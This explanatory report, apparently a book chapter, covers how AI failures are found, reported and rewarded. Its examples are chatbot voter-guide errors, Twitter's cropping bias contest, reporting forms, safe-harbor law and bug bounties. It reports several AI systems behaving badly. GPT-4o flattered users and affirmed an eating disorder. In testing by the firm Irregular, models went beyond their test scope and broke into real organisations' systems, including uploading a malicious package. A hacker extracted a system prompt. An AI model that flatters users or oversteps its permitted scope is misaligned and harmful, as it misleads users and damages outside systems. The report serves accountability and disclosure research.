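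For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and checked more than 3,000 of the results. ChatGPT put one Georgia county in the wrong congressional district because it had relied on a website whose content was largely AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used it and corrected the page.

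The newspaper's figures also show why an error rate needs to be reported with the share of cases where the chatbot gave no answer. The chatbots failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong in 22% of cases. That means about 41% of the guides had the right district and 11% had the wrong one. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest district errors, but only because they usually didn't name a district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were each wrong for more than one address in five.

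Requests for comment seem to have prompted changes even before the article came out. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded. Microsoft said it was looking into Copilot's results. Anthropic pointed to its model testing and to a new partnership that brings official voting information into Claude.

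Other tests gave quite different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but answers were often incomplete and inconsistent. These tests used different questions, products and standards, so the fall from about half in 2024 to 36% and then 13.9% can't be read as a trend. Together they show only that errors were common enough for reporters to find easily.

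### Everyday algorithm auditing

Ordinary users can investigate a system without a newsroom's resources. Researchers use the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for users detecting, examining and questioning harmful behaviour in the course of normal use. The 2021 paper of that name describes this as work that people often do together.

Public investigation of a failure typically begins when someone notices a bad output and posts it. Other people reply with their own examples, including some that don't fit the pattern. They suggest explanations and test them, usually by changing one detail at a time. Twitter users did this when they swapped the positions of faces in photos to see which ones the site's automatic cropping would favour. If enough people join in, the company may respond.

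The members of a group like this have different accounts, languages and interests, and together they can try more explanations in an afternoon than a single tester could. But they rarely agree on a sample in advance or record attempts that showed nothing.

Some failures are invisible to individual users. A defendant scored by COMPAS could suspect that a high score was unfair, but couldn't have worked out the false positive rate for Black defendants without thousands of other people's scores and arrest records. Everyday auditing works best when people can see the mistake in a single output or by comparing a few.

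### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Many users soon reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). One user, evidently testing the model as a red teamer would, pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

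OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the best account of what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good. It had also run an *A/B test*, giving a small number of users the new version so it could compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no evaluation for it.

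OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was probably a poor check on this problem. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this favoured agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the product, so a model trained to win approval would tend to look better on it.

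OpenAI withdrew the update quickly:

- Thursday 24 April: The rollout began, and OpenAI completed it the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

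It is hard to say how much the public posts contributed to this, because OpenAI did not separate complaints on social media from what it could see in its own data. It wrote that it had monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. The posts did make the problem harder to play down. Willison (2025) thought it notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all, and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

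The flattery was common enough for tests to find. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but it would have taken only a few people to notice the problem in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's own testers partly noticed it, but they lacked a clear name for it and enough influence to stop the release. Outsiders supplied the name and the influence within a weekend.

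They could also point to OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document that describes how the company's models should behave and that ruled out sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against it. Unlike the COMPAS result, the behaviour was therefore a flaw by the developer's own rules, and OpenAI did not dispute this.

Hobbyists were less successful at finding the cause. Fortune reported that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. Pliny compared it with the prompt after the rollback and pointed to changes that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency repair, so the differences may show part of the fix rather than the original cause. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to the model's training,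 which no one outside the company could have seen.

### Failures that attract little attention

People share outputs that are funny, shocking or easy to understand, and ChatGPT's flattery was all three. They are less likely to share a chatbot answer that gives last year's voter registration deadline, because it is less entertaining and the person who relies on it may not discover the mistake until it is too late to vote.

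Sharing only the striking results can also suggest a pattern where none exists. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a chatbot five times to choose between two equally good job applications, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the chatbot picks at random. About 31 users will see it choose the man all five times, and about 31 will see it choose the woman all five times. If only people in the first group post their results, readers will see about 31 posts that seem to show bias toward men. Testers can avoid this by deciding on the number of attempts beforehand and publishing all of them.

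A failure can be real even if nobody can repeat it, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. If a prompt produces a failure 5% of the time, someone who tries it ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or the user's settings. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, so two people could have typed the same words and got different answers. After the rollback, no one could check an old screenshot against the live product. A full transcript with the date, the model's name and the number of attempts is much better evidence than a screenshot, though a screenshot can still help a developer work out where to look.

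Some groups are less likely to be heard even when a failure affects them badly. Gardner reported that in the midterm test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The researchers found the gap because they asked the same questions in both languages. A reporter who tried a few prompts only in English would have missed it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of 2,400 answers in ten states, also looked for language gaps. Journalists tend to investigate where records are available, so they can miss failures elsewhere. A county that used COMPAS in a state with weaker records laws would have been a less attractive choice than Broward.

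ProPublica also compared men and women. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A high rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, which is unfair by the same measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS's treatment of race. Northpointe already sold a remedy, a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Few people took up this finding, and the argument that followed the investigation was mostly about race.

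## Where a report goes and what protects the person who sends it

Journalists can publish what they find, but someone who notices a single error at work usually needs a company to fix it. That person has to work out which company to tell, what to say, and whether further testing could get them banned or sued.

Suppose a nurse uses the chatbot in a hospital's records software to draft a leaflet for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient should take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, but the leaflet says once a day, an error that can kill. A hospital pharmacist corrects the leaflet before the patient sees it and wants to report the mistake.

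### Choosing a recipient

The fault could lie in the AI model, in the instructions the software company gave it, or in how the hospital set it up. The pharmacist can't tell which from the leaflet, and may not know whose model the software uses.

AI researchers also find this step hard. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for the FLARE-AI paper, looking them up between July 2025 and January 2026. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even more were unaware of the organisations that coordinate security reports across companies.

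Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers, and the other eight to outside organisations. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, and CISA, a US government agency, handle security problems in all kinds of software. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems. AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database are public catalogues of AI failures. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bug bounty platform that connects people who find flaws with developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a reporting framework that some governments use internally, but it has no public reporting form.

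| System | What it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
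| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All of these | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | All of these | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD | All of these | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

The methotrexate error has harmed nobody, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use it, so it counts as a hazard. None of the four developer forms covers hazards. OpenAI's content form comes closest because it is meant for ordinary users, but Longpre and colleagues classed its scope as safety incidents. The public catalogues accept hazards, but the people who run them can't repair the model. Other companies may be even harder to reach. Piao, Li and Woods studied the policies of 264 AI vendors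 and found that many had no clearly defined channel.

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offer a route to publication. The figure of eight doesn't measure how often those processes are used. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

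### One form for many recipients

The forms range from 7 fields to 53. A longer form can speed up triage, but people are less likely to finish it. Many forms also lack fields for information that developers need. To find the cause of a bad answer from Claude, for example, Anthropic needs to know the version, the mode, and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

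Longpre and colleagues designed a single form to replace this repeated work. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. The list of organisations includes no hospital, law firm or newsroom, so people like the pharmacist had little say in the design.

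The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated?

If the person answers yes to the last question, the form blocks the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

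The other two answers sort reports into four types. If harm has occurred, the report describes a security incident when an attacker may be involved and a real-world incident otherwise. If no harm has occurred, it describes a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard otherwise.

After that, the form requires only six fields, though a finder with more to say can fill in up to 30. The pharmacist might complete it like this:

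| Question or field | Pharmacist's answer |
|---|---|
| Harm already caused? | No, the patient never saw the leaflet |
| Useful to someone with bad intent? | No |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter identifier | Work email address |
| System | Name and version of the chatbot, used inside the hospital's records software |
| Type of flaw | Misinformation |
| Description | The prompt asked for a leaflet for methotrexate 15 mg once a week. The chatbot wrote "once a day". |
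| Impact | Physical harm |
| Date and time | 3 March 2026, 14:10 |

The form's categories draw on lists of AI security risks by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The closest match in those lists for the pharmacist's report is "Misinformation". The paper is a little unclear about anonymity. It lists a reporter identifier as required but says contact details are optional, so the pharmacist could presumably leave out the email address.

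The most useful optional field is probably the one for reproducing the error. If the pharmacist repeats the prompt in ten new conversations and gets the daily dose three times, the developer knows the first answer wasn't a one-off. The form also has separate questions about how serious the flaw is for one person and for society. Academics had pointed out that a fault such as flattery can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions.

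The software then turns the answers into a file with a standard label for each piece of information, so that other organisations' computers can read and sort it. If the pharmacist has named the model, the software suggests its developer and other suitable recipients. The pharmacist can choose who receives the report, or download it and send it personally. The system doesn't keep a central copy, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports about unfixed flaws.

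This helps less if the pharmacist has to select "unknown" for the model, because the software then can't suggest the right developer. The paper lists AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators as possible recipients. The pharmacist would probably still need to report the error separately to the hospital and to any medication-safety scheme. The form also doesn't prepare the reports that some laws require companies to make.

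Even an expert's report can be hard to classify. The paper's sample report describes researchers who extracted part of several OpenAI models through the company's API. It lists the harm as having already occurred, although the researchers found the weakness by testing. It names only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the researchers extracted the whole final layer of two other models, ada and babbage. OpenAI would receive the report either way, but a similar error involving two companies' models could send it to the wrong company.

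Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or leads to more repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements such as the "unknown" option. In the earlier formula for expected reports, N × p × r × q, an easier form could raise q, the share of recognised failures that people report, but it would not change r, the share they recognise. It could also bring in more mistaken or duplicate reports, which would lower the confirmation rate and slow triage.

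### Triage and publication

Once the report arrives, the developer has to reproduce the error, check whether it already knows about it, judge its severity and find the right team, since security, privacy and user support may be separate. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one.

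Companies often change their models without showing a new version number, so the pharmacist should save the full conversation before reporting the error. A session identifier can help the developer find the conversation in its logs.

Developers also want to know whether the finder plans to publish, since a flaw that will soon be public needs faster attention. Only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, included this question. Coordinated disclosure gives the developer time to fix a flaw but doesn't let the developer keep it secret indefinitely. A long delay would make little sense for the methotrexate error, because attackers gain nothing from knowing about it and publishing it would let other pharmacists start checking their leaflets.

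If the same model runs in several products, or several models share a weakness, someone has to tell the other companies, and at present that is usually the person who found the problem.

### The Irregular case

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google shared a problem in 2026 because they all used the same testing company, Irregular. The developers had commissioned the tests, so this was internal evaluation rather than outside discovery. The case is still a useful test of coordination because Irregular already had contacts at all four companies, unlike most people who find failures.

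Irregular ran "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it to them. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked that website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The developers went public one at a time:

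- 23 July: Anthropic began reviewing its test records, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a separate break-in by its own models. It found all three incidents by the next day.
- 27 July: Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.
- 29 July: Irregular told OpenAI that its models were also involved.
- 30 July: Anthropic published its account.
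- 4 August: OpenAI (2026) published its own.
- By 7 August: Meta had confirmed an incident. Irregular would not say whether any other clients had the same problem, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.
- 18 September: Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Wall Street Journal had reported it first, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes.

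Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, but in Anthropic's case, it was Anthropic that warned Irregular. If Irregular's account is right about Google, the company knew for about seven weeks before it said anything in public.

Irregular's August blog post *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Elsewhere the post mentions giving time to "some of the relevant parties", which is closer to what happened. Readers in August could not have known that a fourth developer was involved.

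The companies' accounts also differ on whether this was a single problem. Irregular wrote that it came from one test scenario, but Anthropic said that its three incidents each involved a different scenario. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. All of the incidents involved unintended internet access, but not all involved the matching company name.

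Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the separate announcements changed how people understood the events. Four developers losing control of four models suggests that the models have become dangerously capable, while one badly configured test suggests that the developers need to supervise their supplier better. The argument is mostly fair, but some of the models' behaviour was also worrying. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

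The delay probably did little direct harm. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement, and Google says it contacted the affected organisations. Anthropic had also urged other developers on 30 July to check their own tests. The main harm was that for seven weeks the public did not know the full number of companies involved.

A joint announcement would have given a fuller picture, but it might have come much later because everyone would have had to wait for the slowest company. An agreed deadline would limit that delay. Alternatively, the tester could publish. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute detected models from two developers acting outside the limits of a different test. It told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its own account by the next day.

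OpenAI has since promised clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as records of what a model did. Neither plan would help the pharmacist much, because both concern companies that already work together.

### Terms of service, bans and the law

The pharmacist takes little legal risk by reporting the leaflet, because asking a chatbot to write one is ordinary use. The main danger is accidentally including the patient's personal details. The risks grow when someone tries to make a system misbehave.

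*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most of the sensitive flaws. A company can sue anyone who breaks its terms or close their account. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, points out that the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't let researchers bypass the models' safeguards even to assess threats to US national security.

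A ban can end a research project, because most leading models require an account and their outputs aren't public. The 2024 paper reports that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It cites an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, and Southen also co-wrote the paper.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and a company might argue that breaking its terms removes that authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The department's definition of such research also covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

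The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office allows some exceptions for security research. In 2024 it declined to recommend one for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201.

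Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that the rules lead some researchers to choose safer subjects, such as text instead of images, and others to delay publication or share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so they can't show how much research the rules prevent. Fear of the rules also came up during the FLARE-AI consultation. The original form had a field labelled "policy violations", and filling it in seemed to mean admitting wrongdoing, so the designers renamed it "potential policy violations".

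Anonymity offers limited protection. A finder can leave out their name, but a session identifier or full transcript, which makes the report easier to check, may also lead the developer to their account.

### The safe harbor proposal and later promises

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. A *legal safe harbor* would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbor* would protect them from account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI.

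The technical promise not to ban researchers matters because a company that has agreed not to sue can still close their accounts, and a ban is much cheaper than a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

The proposal would extend the Justice Department's idea of good faith from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules normally forbid. This would cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm.

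Companies' own promises are often still narrower. OpenAI invites security researchers and good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. IBM (2025) protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines as testing or investigating a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. That definition doesn't clearly cover someone who reports that an AI system gave a wrong dose of methotrexate.

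The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a broader framework in January 2026, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It gives companies standard wording for authorising AI testing and protecting the people who do it. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety research and work on unintended outputs that can affect security. This is closer to the 2024 proposal, but each company chooses whether to adopt it, so researchers still need to check whether a particular company has.

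A written promise is useful even when the researcher may have broken no law. HackerOne explains that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a data breach, and that a company's clear authorisation can help separate research from an attack. HackerOne's safe harbor terms exclude extortion and advise researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith, they are supposed to look to common practice in security research.

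However, a company can only make promises for itself. If the pharmacist began testing the chatbot more aggressively, the model developer's safe harbor would not bind the company that sells the records software or stop the hospital from disciplining the pharmacist.

### Why developers limit testing

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A researcher and a criminal may type the same request for malware, and the developer can't infer their intentions from the prompt. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accept that the terms also deter malicious users.

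Abusers would claim to be researchers if that were enough to avoid a ban. Suppose 10,000 accounts break the rules on dangerous content, and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If all the researchers and 5% of the others claim to be doing research, the company will receive 595 claims, of which only 17% are true. It would have to investigate every claim or let many abusers continue.

Publication can also help abusers. Longpre and colleagues write in the FLARE-AI paper that people often post ways around a model's safeguards on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A developer may reasonably want time to fix the safeguards before thousands of people can copy the method, but this reason for delay is much weaker for errors like the wrong dose.

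Testing can also harm outsiders. Professionals ran the Irregular tests with the developers' permission, and the models still broke into real companies. Requiring researchers to stay within an agreed scope protects people who never consented to the tests. But it doesn't justify banning someone who tests a chatbot's answers without touching anyone else's systems.

Some companies deal with the problem by approving researchers in advance, which lets them check who is asking but also choose their critics. The 2024 paper says that companies seemed to favour applicants with connections to their staff, and that some other applicants never received a reply. It proposes that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets protected accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

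Universities could keep out many impostors without giving developers control over who tests their models, but they might also exclude hobbyists and professionals with no academic connection. Anyone could appeal, but only after being banned. The two would work better together, with advance approval for planned research on dangerous topics and a quick appeal for people like the pharmacist, who start testing only after finding a mistake.

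## Bug bounties and the price of outside reports

A safe harbor reduces the risk of reporting a flaw, and a bug bounty adds a reward. Companies often run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and passes on the payments. The rewards are only part of the cost, because somebody has to read every report, including those that earn nothing.

### How a bounty works

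A company that starts a bug bounty publishes the bounty's *scope*, meaning the products it wants people to test and the kinds of flaws it will pay for. It also sets rules for testing, such as staying away from other customers' data, and may promise safe harbor to people who follow them. Anyone who finds a flaw within the scope sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce it.

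The company's staff then decide whether the flaw is real and how severe it is. Payment usually depends on severity, which gives people a reason to exaggerate it. The makers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, said the top reward was why every report arrived labelled critical.

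If two people report the same flaw, a bounty normally pays only the first. Otherwise a group of friends could sell one discovery several times. The second finder may have worked just as hard but isn't paid, and staff still have to read the second report closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate. In the Chromium and Firefox data, only about 9% of vulnerabilities had a second finder. Stenberg (2026) explained in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that duplicates are now a regular problem for curl because many people run the same AI tools on the same code.

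### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

In 2021 Twitter ran what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. Its users had already found the original problem for free.

From 2018, Twitter used a model to crop photos by predicting which part people would look at first. On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Many other users ran tests over the weekend, and the most popular posts eventually drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

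Twitter reported in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the model for bias before release and found none. For each pair of groups, such as Black and white people, it had put a face from each group in one image, noted which one the model scored higher, and repeated this 200 times.

But 200 trials are too few to reliably reveal a small bias. An unbiased model would pick each group about half the time, and in a sample that size, chance alone can move the result by seven percentage points in either direction. If Twitter looked only for differences larger than that, it had about a one in five chance of noticing a model that picked white faces 54% of the time.

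That was roughly the real figure. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test for Twitter with 10,000 pairs of celebrity photos for each comparison, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. The model picked the white face over the Black one in 54% of pairs and the woman over the man in 58%, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). It picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

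The users had been right about race, but the tests did not support two of their other claims. Some had posted examples in which the model favored men over women, but the larger test found that it favored women overall. Others had complained that it cropped photos of women to show their bodies. The researchers checked 100 photos of each sex and found that the crop missed the head in at most three per group, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

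One user had run a more careful experiment with 92 pairs of faces, in which the model favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues suspect that the plain white background caused this, because the model seems to respond to contrast, but they call this explanation speculative.

Equalising the percentages would not have solved the whole problem, because the crop centres on the single point in a photo that the model scores highest. A tiny difference in scores can therefore determine who is cropped out, and the result will be the same every time someone posts that photo. Yee and colleagues recommended giving users more control. By May 2021 Twitter had begun showing photos of standard shapes in full on phones.

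Two months later, Twitter (2021) opened the bounty by sharing the model and its code and inviting anyone with a HackerOne account to look for harms that its own researchers had missed. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totaled $7,000.

The organisers had received eight entries hours before the deadline and about 32 by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to grade them. Kyra Yee told Tech Brew that judging a security bounty is fairly simple, because either you can hack into something or you can't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair. The scoring system gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, liked much of the system but objected to these extra points, because some of the worst harms fall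 on small groups such as transgender people. The organisers added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher in Switzerland, won first prize for finding that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked people in wheelchairs, and that it was more likely to show English text than Arabic in memes. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes a test of whether the model treated signs of wealth differently, which found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

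Through a 2021 contest that took $7,000 and a hectic weekend, Twitter learned about several kinds of bias that its own four-month investigation had not covered. Participants had the unusual advantage of being able to run the model themselves as often as they liked. But Twitter had already stopped most automatic cropping, so the winners' findings could change little. The unpaid complaints it received in 2020 probably improved the product more than the contest did. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and described it as a one-off.

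### Which flaws AI companies pay for

Most AI companies don't ask for reports like these. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, including changes up to August 2025. It found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no channel that the researchers could find. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8% lacked one.

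Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. The earliest mention, by the travel site Tripadvisor in 2018, was an exclusion. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy doesn't mention them, but someone deciding whether to test the tool couldn't count on that.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaw:

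| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without the right permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (*model extraction*) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in text that the model reads (*prompt injection*) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safeguards (*jailbreaking*) | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up content (*hallucination*) | 1 | 6 |

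The numbers are small because only 48 companies mentioned AI, but a flaw is clearly most likely to qualify if it resembles an ordinary security problem. The policies accepted hallucinations in only one of seven mentions.

Many of the clinicians and all the lawyers in the earlier cases found hallucinations. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot has invented a court decision often can't claim a bounty. The pharmacist who caught the daily dose of methotrexate could claim one only if the company accepts reports of "harmful output", which policies accepted in 10 of the 22 mentions. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about misinformation, discrimination and toxic content, yet such content made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies in the AI Incident Database. That share may be too high, because the database relies heavily on news reports.

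Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact, by which they often meant an impact on security. That is reasonable for a programme whose staff protect accounts and data, but a model that gives someone the wrong drug dose can do more damage than many data leaks. Seven companies said they expected the model to behave this way. This is a weaker argument, since a company can expect errors and still want to know which ones occur.

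Another five companies cited a lack of reproducibility. Meta, for example, excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". An error that appears in only three of ten attempts is still real, though staff can waste hours on a report they can't confirm.

Two companies said they couldn't patch such flaws. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but when a language model gives the wrong dose of methotrexate, no line of code contains the error. OpenAI wrote that model problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It sent people who found them to a separate form and offered no reward.

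Hallucinations are also hard to price. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of medical questions wrong and its maker pays $100 per error. Someone who asked 10,000 questions and checked the answers could claim $10,000 for 100 errors, although a handful of causes might explain them all. The company could pay once per cause, but it often can't tell whether two wrong answers have the same one. It might do better to pay for evidence of a pattern, such as a model confusing daily and weekly doses of several drugs. Twitter's contest paid for reports in roughly this way, which is partly why it needed judges.

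Of the 33 bug bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more, and four paid less.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty to pay for reports of problems that create a real risk of abuse or harm, even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

Much of OpenAI's bounty concerns *agents*, AI systems that act for a user, such as by browsing the web. OpenAI accepts reports that text from a third party can hijack someone's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents, if the harm is plausible and material. Beyond agents, the bounty covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade controls such as account bans.

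A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, which makes triage much easier. If a flaw appears in half of attempts, staff who try five times have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 5% of attempts, they would need 59 tries for a 95% chance.

But the rule also excludes some serious flaws. A hijacking that succeeds one time in five would affect about 200 of every 1,000 people an attacker targeted. Luck can also determine whether a borderline flaw qualifies. A flaw that works exactly half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, and the announcement doesn't specify how many attempts count.

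OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme. It also excludes general ways around its content policy with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

If the pharmacist's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the report would easily meet the first condition. It might meet the second if the error came from a badly written instruction that OpenAI could change, but probably not if the only fix were to retrain the model. The clause still reflects much of the old objection that model flaws can't be fixed individually, but it lets OpenAI make exceptions.

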